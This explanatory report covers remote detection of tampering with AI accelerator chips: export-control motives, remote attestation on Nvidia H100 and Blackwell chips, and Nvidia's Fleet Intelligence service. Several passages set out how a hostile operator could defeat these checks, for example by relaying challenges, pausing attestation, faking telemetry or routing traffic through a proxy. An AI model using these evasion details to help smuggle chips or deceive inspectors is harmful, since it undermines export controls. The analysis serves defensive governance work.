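# Detecting Tampering with AI Chips through Remote Reports and Missed Check-ins

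## Why detect tampering from a distance, and what a chip can report

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large matrices, far faster than an ordinary computer chip. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100 and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin families. Some of these chips can sign statements about their own identity and firmware, and software on the computers around them can send operating data to a distant service. Remote tamper detection uses these reports, and gaps in them, to find out whether someone has tampered with a chip. Tampering here means unauthorized physical or firmware changes that alter what a chip does, what it reports or which limits it obeys.

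### Control after the sale

Interest in detecting tampering remotely comes mostly from governments. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that exporters and Commerce Department officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip after export. The paper retells a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

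The other possible use, still hypothetical, is verifying agreements between states. If two governments promised to limit the size of AI training runs, each would want evidence about the other's data centers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why hardware is an attractive source of that evidence. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. High-end AI chips for data centers were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules about them would affect little else.

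Depending on the proposal, a chip might have to prove which country it is in, keep a count of its computation, or hold a license (a signed, expiring permission without which the chip is designed to stop or slow down). All of these fail if the owner can secretly alter the chip.

### An adversary who holds the hardware

The operator is whoever runs the data center and controls the chip's host computer, network and surroundings. Most chip security is designed for an operator who is trustworthy or, at worst, might look at customers' data, but here the operator may be the one tampering with the chip.

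Existing protections are poorly suited to that situation. Many rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current TEEs depend on trusting that people with physical access will not attack them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) similarly finds that vendors do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

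How bad this is depends on the attacker. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into tiers by their means:

- Commercial firms dodging fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the logic, for instance firmware with weak start-up checks or faulty code for validating licenses.
- Well-funded non-state groups could add physical tricks with tools on open sale. They might infer secrets from a chip's power draw, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a license.
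- States have semiconductor laboratories that can open the package, probe the wiring and edit circuits with a focused ion beam.

Defending against the last group is hard partly because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, much of the literature on protecting hardware concerns smart cards and microcontrollers rather than AI accelerators. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so any sealed enclosure around it has to let heat out without giving attackers a way in. Attackers' tools, including electron microscopes and ion beams, are also getting cheaper.

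Ansari argues that editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state, so a backdoor planted during design or manufacture is the more serious worry. That seems right for physical changes to circuits, but the argument is weaker for secret keys. Once a laboratory has copied a key out of a chip, it can keep signing false reports in that chip's name at almost no further cost.

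### Preventing and detecting

If nobody can yet make an accelerator that a state can't tamper with, a fallback is to make tampering detectable. O'Gara and colleagues give the standard terms. A tamper-proof measure puts tampering beyond the means of every relevant attacker, while a tamper-resistant one makes it too expensive for only some of them. A tamper-evident measure doesn't prevent an attack, but it lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that one has happened. A tamper-respondent measure reacts to an attack, for example by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure.

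Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing chips, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies what states declare about their nuclear material but cannot remotely disable a facility. CNAS also thought tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

The usefulness of detection depends largely on whether the operator minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish "covertly adversarial" settings, where attackers will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, from "openly adversarial" ones, where they don't care about being discovered. Detection can deter covert attackers, but it only exposes open ones, so someone must then respond in another way, such as by refusing further sales.

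### What inspection visits miss

Ordinary tamper evidence still needs a person to come and look. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but labor-intensive and impossible to do continuously; an inspector who comes twice a year sees the chips on only two days.

Inspectors who visit in person can also be deceived. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting AI servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real machines were supposed to be, then reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker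 preparing the replicas, allegedly using a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers. The defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

A replica has no working chip, so it cannot sign anything. If the inspectors had demanded a fresh signature from each server, the stickers would not have helped. But someone could have forwarded the inspectors' challenges to the genuine servers, wherever they were by then, and sent back their signatures. Because of this trick, called a relay, a valid signature does not by itself prove that the chip is at the site being inspected.

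### Who is involved, and the cryptography they use

The manufacturer builds the chip, gives it a secret key and publishes what its approved firmware should look like. The chip sits in a host computer, an ordinary server that the operator controls. The verifier is the party or service that receives the chip's reports and judges them. It could be the manufacturer, a regulator or a treaty body. In current arrangements, the chip has no separate connection to the verifier, so its reports travel through the host and the operator's network. The operator can therefore delay or discard any report, and can rewrite any that cryptography does not protect.

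Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts it up and runs its hardware. Instead of sending all of its firmware to be checked, the device computes a hash of it, a short string of fixed length that a public formula derives from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one bit gives a completely different one. With a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same hash. The device records a hash of its firmware or configuration, called a measurement, and includes it in its signed report. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement that approved firmware should give.

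A hash alone proves little, because the operator could send the correct one. A digital signature addresses this by showing that the hash came from the chip. The chip holds a secret attestation key *k*, and anyone may have the matching public key *p*. The chip uses *k* to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can check the signature with *p*, but nobody can feasibly produce it without *k*. The manufacturer issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that *p* belongs to a genuine chip.

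Put together, these make remote attestation, a procedure in which a device signs evidence about its identity and state so that a distant verifier can check it:

1. The verifier sends a nonce *n*, a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old report.
2. The chip returns its measurement *m* and a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, (*m*, *n*)).
3. The verifier accepts if the certificate for *p* is valid, *s* checks out against *p*, and *m* equals the reference value.

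A successful check shows that something with a genuine chip's key signed the reported values after the challenge was sent. Concluding that the chip measured itself accurately, or that the key never left the chip, requires further assumptions.

### Three kinds of signal

A signed report can have the wrong content, such as a measurement that matches no approved firmware. The operator cannot forge the signature, so a bad measurement deserves attention, although the firmware may only be out of date. A competent cheater will try hard to block such reports.

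Unusual telemetry, meaning operating data such as temperature, power, clock speed and errors, can suggest tampering. Host software usually collects this data and the chip does not sign it, so an operator who controls the host can fake it. Normal-looking telemetry from a hostile operator is therefore weak evidence that a chip is intact, though faking consistent data for months takes some effort.

The remaining signal is a missed check-in, which is a scheduled report from the chip that does not reach the verifier in time. Anyone can cause a missed check-in by unplugging a cable, but producing a valid signed report requires a working chip or its key.

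### One chip, two days

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for its data-center chips, shows roughly what a chip reports on an ordinary day. NVIDIA's post introducing the service describes a small program on the host, the agent, that streams telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud in near real time. The agent's documentation (NVIDIA, 2026) lists the GPU's power, temperature, clocks, utilization, memory and error events, along with the host's own processor, memory, disk and network use. Daily or on demand, the agent also obtains signed measurements from the GPU and passes them to an attestation service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or fail that the operator sees on a dashboard. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* specifies that the service keeps its data for 365 days by default. An ordinary day therefore produces mostly unsigned telemetry and perhaps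 one signed check. The software cannot disable a GPU. Under a licensing scheme, the chip would also have to renew its permission periodically.

Now suppose that a technician takes the card out of its rack. What the verifier sees depends on what happens next.

| Event | Signed report | Telemetry | Check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician shuts down the server and pulls the card | None without power | Load falls, then the stream ends | The next one is missed |
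| A laboratory opens the package | None | None | Still missing |
| The card returns with altered firmware | Wrong measurement, if the part that measures is intact | Perhaps unusual power or clock speeds | Resume |
| The card goes, unaltered, into a server in another building | Passes | Host details change, unless the operator fakes them | Resume |
| The card stays away and the operator invents its telemetry | Missing, or an old one with the wrong nonce | Looks normal | Signed ones are missed |
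| The laboratory has copied the key and signs in the card's name | Passes | Whatever the operator chooses | On time |

The physical attack falls in the second row, where the chip has no power and sends nothing. O'Gara and colleagues point out the same weakness in electronic safeguards generally, and suggest backup batteries or even a continuous power supply during shipment. Without such power, the verifier sees the chip only before and after the attack. Routine replacement of a faulty card also looks like the first row.

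A missing report is informative only if the chip was expected to send one, and a chip outside the reporting scheme never does. When Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was voluntary, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to take part. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud firms that specialize in renting out accelerators. It gave no timetable, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues cite one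 frontier developer that uses more than 100,000 H100s to train its systems.

### How mature the approach is

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have functional prototypes or production systems, while "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear path to implementation. Remote attestation is rated near-term when built on existing commercial TEEs, but requires R&D at governance grade, where it must resist a state with physical access to the chip.

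These grades are one author's judgments from the published literature, made without a formal expert panel. The near-term grade may already be too cautious. Ansari's entry combines attestation with cryptographic licensing, which requires more from the hardware than reporting does. It also dates from April 2026, a month before Fleet Intelligence became generally available. A commercial service that checks signed measurements daily looks "currently deployable" by the scale's definition, at least where the operator cooperates.

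The governance-grade rating is harder to dispute. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to secure the hardware adequately, and Ansari reports an estimate of four more years for such chips to become widespread. Meanwhile, the stock of chips without these protections keeps growing, which is why O'Gara and colleagues especially value measures that work on hardware already in use. Reporting through firmware and host software can work on some of that hardware. Nvidia's fleet service, for example, collects telemetry from the H100 and other Hopper chips but doesn't provide attestation for them.

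## How an accelerator signs a report about itself

The H100 and other Hopper chips can sign reports about themselves, although Nvidia's fleet service does not collect them. Nvidia added the function for confidential computing, which prevents the owner of a rented machine from reading the customer's data. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a compartment that the host's main processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the host. Before sending data to a GPU, the customer wants evidence that the GPU is genuine. A regulator looking for tampering could use the same procedure, since in both cases the party under suspicion runs the host.

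Nvidia describes the design only in outline. Most of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic between an H100 and its host.

### Keys and certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret device identity key into each chip's fuses, which are tiny switches that can change only once. When the chip starts up, it combines this key with measurements of some of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. It signs a certificate for the attestation key with the device identity key. A chip that starts with different firmware should derive a different attestation key, but the exact inputs are uncertain because another version of the source paper lists fuse settings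 instead of firmware measurements.

Anyone can make a pair of keys and sign a certificate for them, so the verifier needs a chain of certificates that ends with someone it already trusts. An H100's chain has five:

- the attestation certificate, which the chip signs with its device identity key
- the device identity certificate, in which Nvidia confirms that the device identity key belongs to a genuine GPU
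- Nvidia's provisioner, model and root certificates, which link the chip's identity to the company itself.

The chip supplies only its attestation and device identity certificates. The rest of the certificate chain comes from Nvidia's driver on the host, and a hostile operator could have altered that driver. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, so a chain built on a fake root fails verification.

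### Verified boot and measurement

Besides the circuits that do arithmetic, a GPU contains several small processors that manage it. In verified boot, which Nvidia calls secure boot, each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. Gu and colleagues describe this order on Hopper:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from code fixed in the silicon, which checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware. Some boards also have an external security chip that checks it.
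2. Nvidia's driver puts two firmware images for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which handles the GPU's general management, into ordinary host memory. It sends the FSP the location of the starter image, along with that image's hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies the starter image and verifies it.
3. The starter image runs, then copies and verifies the main image, and the GSP starts.
4. The GSP starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which Nvidia designed for confidential computing.

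A hostile operator controls the host memory in step 2 and can swap the firmware images there. But it cannot sign altered firmware without Nvidia's key, so the FSP should reject that firmware before it runs. Measurements are useful for cases that verified boot misses, such as when an attacker exploits a flaw to skip the signature check or loads old firmware that Nvidia signed but has since replaced.

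According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its fuses, its VBIOS (start-up firmware stored on the card) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Nvidia's GPU attestation does not check the driver itself, although Nvidia labels some of its reference values "driver". A forum user who assumed that these values were hashes of the driver on the host loaded a modified driver module and found that the check still passed.

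### The challenge and the signed report

The verifier generates a nonce and the driver passes it to the GPU. The driver and GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that specifies how a device presents its certificates, proves it holds a key and returns signed measurements. For its network chips, NVIDIA (2025) lists a separate command for each of these: GET_CERTIFICATE, CHALLENGE and GET_MEASUREMENTS. On the H100, the GSP runs the software that answers SPDM requests.

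The returned report contains the nonce and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component or setting. Another block of data identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The chip signs all of this with its attestation key.

### How the verifier judges it

NVIDIA runs three online services for checking these reports. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the first, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), describes a cloud service that compares evidence from GPUs with reference values and issues a signed token, a short statement of the result that other software can check. NRAS has been generally available since July 2023, according to NVIDIA's release notes. A second service supplies Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), signed files that list the reference values for a particular version of the firmware. The third uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to check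 whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, meaning withdrawn it before it expires.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the individual results that a verifier can return, and the account by Gu and colleagues together give roughly this sequence:

1. The verifier checks the certificate chain up to its own copy of the root and asks the OCSP service about the certificates. The answer for each is good, revoked or unknown. These requests carry their own nonce, so the operator cannot replay an old "good" for a certificate that Nvidia has since revoked.
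2. It checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate, and compares the nonce with the one it sent. It also checks that the certificate and the report give the same firmware identifier.
3. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, fetches the manifests for those versions, and checks the manifests' signatures and certificates.
4. It compares each measurement with the values that the manifests allow.
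5. It combines the results into a single pass or fail. The detailed results also show whether verified boot was on and whether the GPU's debugging functions were enabled.

Intel (2026), which runs a competing attestation service, publishes a sample result in which Blackwell GPUs pass every check. The manifests' certificates expire in late 2027, but the chips' own certificate chains last until the end of the year 9999. A chip's identity therefore never expires in practice, so Nvidia has to revoke it if something goes wrong.

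A pass or fail result alone is not much help to someone investigating tampering. The oldest of the three result formats that NVIDIA documents could list each mismatched record with its measured and expected values, but the newer two give only success or failure. A verifier that keeps the raw report and the manifests can still compare them to find the mismatches.

Failing the check does not by itself stop the chip. In confidential mode, a GPU accepts no work until someone switches it to a "Ready" state, but NVIDIA leaves that step to the user or to the software that manages the machine, so an operator could presumably make the switch even after a failed check. A missing result can also come from a problem with the verifier. Intel warns that if NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel's service may return an error instead of a token, and the nonce may expire before the check finishes.

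### Four reports and the checks that catch them

Suppose version 2 of a chip's VBIOS is current, while version 1 is genuine but has a known security flaw. The manifest for version 2 lists the hash a41c, and the manifest for version 1 lists 5d90 (real hashes are dozens of characters long). Today the verifier sends the nonce 83b6. All four reports below carry a valid signature from a genuine chip.

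| Report | VBIOS version | Measurement | Nonce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2 | a41c | 83b6 | Passes |
| Altered firmware | 2 | e7f2 | 83b6 | Fails the measurement comparison |
| Old but genuine firmware | 1 | 5d90 | 83b6 | Matches its manifest, so only the manifest's status or a minimum-version rule can catch it |
| Yesterday's healthy report, replayed | 2 | a41c | 1f4a | Fails the nonce check |

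Changing e7f2 to a41c, or 1f4a to 83b6, on the way to the verifier would break the signature. Verified boot should reject altered firmware before it starts, in which case the verifier probably gets no report. A report that shows altered firmware should therefore be rare, because the attacker must have got past verified boot's signature check without also taking control of the measuring code. An attacker who controls that code can report a41c, and none of these checks will detect the change.

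A report from old firmware can pass because the verifier uses the version in the report to choose the manifest. It fetches the manifest for version 1 and finds that 5d90 is correct. To make old firmware fail, Nvidia can revoke the certificate behind that manifest. It can also put the certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the verifier's result. If Nvidia does neither, the report passes until the manifest's certificate expires, unless the verifier sets its own minimum version. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported" for Hopper servers in confidential mode. That might mean that the hardware prevents it, or only that Nvidia will not help customers who try. Either way, a verifier concerned about tampering should probably set a minimum version, because an operator might try to reinstall old firmware to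 exploit a known flaw in it.

### The general roles in RFC 9334

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines general terms for this procedure in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). An attester produces evidence about itself. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The verifier judges the evidence, and a relying party acts on the verdict.

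The GPU is the attester, and the relying party is the customer or regulator deciding whether to trust it. Nvidia fills all the other roles when NRAS evaluates the evidence. The IETF allows one organization to hold several roles, but a regulator using NRAS would depend on Nvidia for the chip's identity, the definition of good firmware and the verdict. Switching verifiers reduces this dependence only partly. Intel's service can evaluate GPU evidence with locally installed software instead of calling NRAS, but it still gets its manifests and certificate statuses from Nvidia.

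RFC 9334 also describes two ways to deliver the verdict. In the "passport" model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. Under the passport model, an operator could hide tampering by reusing a good token from last month. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the nonce itself and checking that the token contains it, since Nvidia's tokens include the nonce. A cloud customer can run the verifying software inside its own confidential virtual machine, but a regulator has little reason to believe a verdict from software on the operator's machine unless an outside service has signed it.

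### What a valid report leaves open

NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A valid report is good evidence that a system is authentic, if nobody has stolen the key, but only partial evidence that it is unmodified and operating as intended.

The nonce shows that the chip signed the report recently, but the hashes in the report may be older. The IETF gives the example of a device that saves values when it starts up and signs them later, once it has a network connection and a nonce. Nvidia calls the values in its reports "runtime measurements", but that term doesn't specify when the chip took them. If the chip hashes firmware only as the firmware loads, an attacker can exploit a bug in the running code without changing the hash. Requiring a restart before each check would remove some of these attacks, but it would interrupt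 work, and the attacker could repeat the exploit afterwards.

Measurements also cover only code and settings, so someone who rewired the part of the chip that enforces a limit, but left the firmware alone, would change none of the hashes. The IETF calls a component a "root of trust" if somebody has to vouch for it because no evidence about it exists. On an H100, these would include the start-up code fixed in the silicon and the circuits that run it. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip's package from their threat model, arguing that the dense, layered packaging makes such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a cloud company spying on its customers, but a state with plenty of chips to practice on might accept the losses.

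The report identifies the chip but not its location. None of the results NVIDIA lists includes a location, so an answer relayed from a chip elsewhere would pass every check above.

The report also doesn't show what work the GPU is doing. The same firmware can run whether the chip is training a large language model or simulating the weather. Programs reach the GPU through the host's driver, which the GPU does not measure, so the GPU's signature would not protect a usage counter built into the driver. Attesting the host at the same time could fill part of this gap. Intel's service can check a report about the confidential virtual machine together with the GPU's, and a verifier could in principle compare the software in that machine with an approved list. But the operator would have to run everything inside such machines, and someone would have to maintain reference values for all the permitted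 software.

### What the independent study could not see

Gu and colleagues could observe what passed between an H100 and its drivers, and they extracted real reports and certificate chains, so there is good reason to trust their account of the certificates, the report's layout and the verifier's steps. They had to infer what happens inside the GPU, because its firmware is closed and they could not monitor its processors directly.

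Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor produces the report. Speakers at Nvidia's GTC conference said the FSP handles attestation, whereas the company's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since users have to trust both processors anyway. That seems right for confidential computing, but the question matters more for physical tampering, where an evaluator would want to know which part of the chip holds the key and what protects it. The start-up order is also uncertain. The claim that the GSP starts SEC2 comes from a forum post by an Nvidia engineer, and the handover happens out of sight inside the GPU.

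The team also tested how much of the GPU a hostile host can still reach. They read the whole 16-megabyte window that exposes the H100's control registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings and status. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value. Confidential mode cut this to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. Nvidia has not published what each of these fields does, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why they need to stay exposed.

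They found that Nvidia encrypts the commands sent between the driver and the GSP, but not most of the bookkeeping data around them. A hostile host might therefore reorder, repeat or drop commands without changing any of the firmware that the chip measures. The biggest gap for detecting tampering is that outsiders cannot confirm from the traffic that the chip computes its hashes correctly from the code it actually runs, so they still have to take Nvidia's word for it.

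### Which chips support it

All of these experiments used Hopper chips. Support varies in other generations, and Nvidia's documentation is sometimes out of date. Nvidia still describes its check of the chip's generation as accepting only Hopper and the generation before it, Ampere, but Blackwell chips pass that check in Intel's sample result.

| Generation | Signed reports | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
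| Ampere | Accepted by Nvidia's generation check | None; Nvidia introduced it with Hopper |
| Hopper | H100 supported by NRAS since 2023 and validated by Intel | H100, H200, H20 and H800, each with a minimum VBIOS version |
| Blackwell | B200 validated by Intel | B200, generally available with one GPU per virtual machine |

The minimum versions and the B200's status come from NVIDIA's release notes for its confidential computing software. The H20 and H800 are reduced versions of Hopper that NVIDIA designed for China under US export rules, so some of the chips sold there already have the hardware for signed reports. An operator can produce a signed report without using confidential mode, because NVIDIA's current attestation software also supports "general GPU attestation."

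Findings about Hopper may not carry over to newer chips. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, the reverse of the order Nvidia's engineer gave for Hopper. Signed reports are also spreading to the equipment that connects GPUs. Nvidia lists SPDM attestation for its NVLink 6 switch chip, its BlueField-3 processor and three generations of its ConnectX network adapters. A verifier could therefore ask for evidence about some of a cluster's networking hardware as well as its accelerators.

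## Fleet monitoring as it runs today

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence routinely uses signed reports, along with a much larger stream of unsigned operating data. It is probably the closest existing system to the remote checks that governments want, although Nvidia built it to help data-center owners keep their own machines running well.

### From optional tool to requirement

*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (The Star, December 2025), a Reuters report, described software Nvidia had demonstrated privately that could indicate which country a chip was in. The day after Reuters published it, Nvidia announced an opt-in service for monitoring usage, configuration and errors, without mentioning smuggling. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

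The requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, announced on 30 November 2026, changed the service's purpose. Nvidia wants these firms to use it to verify the identity and location of their products in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The next day, lawmakers were due to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as they examined whether the company had done enough to keep its best chips out of China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

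Nvidia has given no start date and, as TechRadar noted, has not disclosed any penalty for firms that refuse, though it could presumably stop selling to them. The requirement doesn't cover American neoclouds, big general-purpose cloud companies, or any buyer that doesn't present itself as a cloud provider, so a shell company that buys chips only to ship them on might never have to install the software.

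Some firms may choose to use Nvidia's monitoring tool because it could help them get export licenses. US rules issued in November 2026 require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, who said his company would adopt the tool if promising to use it helped the company get approval. A smuggler would also want approval, and might install the tool intending to falsify its reports.

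### From the GPU to Nvidia's cloud

The agent on the host gets most of its GPU data through other software. Nvidia's *Architecture* gives the route:

1. Nvidia's driver takes readings from the GPU and passes them through a software library to the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring program that also runs on the operator's machines.
2. The agent collects the readings from DCGM. It also reads the state of the host's processor, memory, disks, network and operating system.
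3. It works out whether each component is healthy and makes the results available locally.
4. If the operator has turned on remote export, the agent sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service.

To turn on remote export, the operator has to enroll the machine. As Nvidia's *Usage* explains, the operator takes a token from its Nvidia account and gives it to the agent, which exchanges the token for a credential and saves the addresses of Nvidia's servers. No GPU signs anything during these steps, so the credential identifies the customer sending the data but not the chip it came from.

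Signed measurements take a separate route, through Nvidia's attestation service. One of the saved addresses is for nonces, so the challenge presumably comes from Nvidia's side. The agent starts each check on its own timer, however, so the operator decides when the chip faces a challenge. Nvidia's *Configuration* gives these defaults:

| Data | Default interval | What the operator can set |
|---|---|---|
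| Telemetry and health data | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Inventory | 1 hour | 5 minutes or longer, or off |
| Attestation | 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer, or off |

The service therefore receives 1,440 uploads of unsigned telemetry for every signed check. Someone could remove a chip from the building after it passes a check at nine in the morning and return it before nine the next day without missing a signed check, although its telemetry would stop unless the operator faked it. Signed checks every five minutes would leave very little time for this. Nvidia's servers could probably handle the extra work. If 100,000 GPUs each sent a report every five minutes, the servers would check about 333 reports a second, compared with just over one a second on the daily schedule.

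The telemetry can also have gaps that aren't caused by tampering. By default, each upload covers only the previous minute, and the agent retries a failed upload up to three times. A network outage that outlasts the retries probably leaves a permanent gap in Nvidia's record, even though the host keeps its own copy for 24 hours.

### Signed and unsigned data

Besides the basic GPU and host readings, the agent monitors the host's operating system and software libraries. It also monitors the links between the GPU and its host, between GPUs, and between servers. It reads the GPU's InfoROM, a small memory on the card that stores configuration data, and can upload information about the machine itself. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, so it should not collect a customer's models or training data.

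The GPU signs only a small part of this.

| Information | Where it comes from | Can a hostile host change it undetected? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and firmware measurements | The GPU's signed report | Not without the attestation key |
| Power, temperature, clock speeds and errors | The GPU, by way of the driver and DCGM | Yes |
| Host hardware and operating system | Software on the host | Yes |
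| Compute zone, the group of machines at one site | The operator | Yes, by typing a different name |

Many GPUs in the service do not send it signed reports. Hopper chips send only telemetry. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the service attests Blackwell and newer chips only on machines that are not in confidential mode, which is surprising because Nvidia developed attestation for that mode. Nvidia gives only one total for the service, so far fewer than 100,000 chips may undergo daily signed checks.

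### Settings the operator controls

Nvidia designed the service for owners, and it lets them control nearly all of it. An operator can:

- leave metrics, events or machine information out of the uploads
- switch off individual monitoring components, or the whole inventory or attestation process
- run the agent offline, so that it writes data to local files
- unenroll the machine, which deletes its credentials and the addresses of Nvidia's servers
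- stop the agent or uninstall it.

Operators have ordinary reasons to do all of these things. For example, Nvidia recommends unenrolling a machine before retiring it. Operators can also mute alerts of a given kind across their whole fleet, according to Nvidia's user guide.

The agent's code is open source, so customers can check what it collects, but an operator could also alter the agent to report false temperatures. Nvidia could ask for proof that the host is running the official version, but software on the host would have to produce it, so the proof would need its own hardware-backed attestation to be convincing.

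Suppose an operator has found a way past verified boot and wants to run altered firmware for a week. It switches off attestation and installs the firmware, then restores the approved version at the end of the week and switches attestation back on. Telemetry arrives every minute throughout, and no signed check fails.

The operator would leave at least one trace. In version 1.9 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, the application programming interface (API), which lets other programs read the service's data, includes the time of each machine's last check. Someone would still have to notice that this time was a week old. The release notes for version 1.2 also mention an alert for agent connectivity, the closest thing in the service to an alarm for missed check-ins. But an agent that keeps sending telemetry might not set it off, and the customer decides who gets notified.

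### Where a reported location comes from

The November requirement depends on knowing where chips are, but Nvidia's documentation is least clear about location. A compute zone might stand for a data center, a state or a country. New machines start as "Unassigned", and the operator assigns them to a zone from a menu. The operator can also name the zone when enrolling a machine, and later change or delete the name. A zone called "Singapore" therefore shows only that the operator says its machines are there.

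In December 2025, an Nvidia official described a more independent method to Reuters. The software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location about as precisely as other internet services can. This works because no signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the responding machine can be.

Nvidia's current pages on the agent's design, settings and commands describe no such measurement. It could still exist, since Nvidia's servers could time the connection without any special setting on the host. The API does have location fields, which version 1.9 renamed from "geoLocation" and "computeZoneGeoLocation" to "location" and "computeZoneLocation". The names alone don't show whether the values come from timing, the machine's internet address or the operator.

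There is good evidence that Nvidia developed delay-based location, but only weak evidence that the current service uses it. Two news reports from December 2026 describe the service differently. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, writes that the software can give a chip's approximate location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service combines communication delays with other measurements, but it names no source and may be repeating the plan from the year before. Nvidia's own announcement gives no method, as TecnoAndroid also noted.

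A working delay measurement could still locate the wrong machine. Nvidia documents a setting that sends the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that forwards it. Suppose an operator moves genuine servers from Malaysia to a prohibited country but keeps a proxy in Malaysia. The chips are unaltered and pass attestation, and the compute zone is still set to "Malaysia". If Nvidia timed only the network connection, it might measure the distance to the proxy instead of the servers. Timing the GPU's signed answer to a fresh nonce would be better, because that answer has to come from wherever the key is.

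### Who receives the data

Press accounts differ on whether the data reach Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *Export-Control Curbs* reported that Nvidia would be able to see how customers use and manage the hardware. TechRadar similarly described a tool that lets Nvidia verify chips during inspections, but in Nvidia's own text, customers verify their own products.

According to Nvidia's technical pages, the agent on an enrolled machine streams data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia also collects anonymous data on faults across all its customers, which it plans to use to predict failures. Nvidia told Reuters that the telemetry is "read only" and that its servers cannot write data to the GPU, so the service cannot control the chip. If the operator never enrolls the machine, or runs the agent offline, the data stay with the operator.

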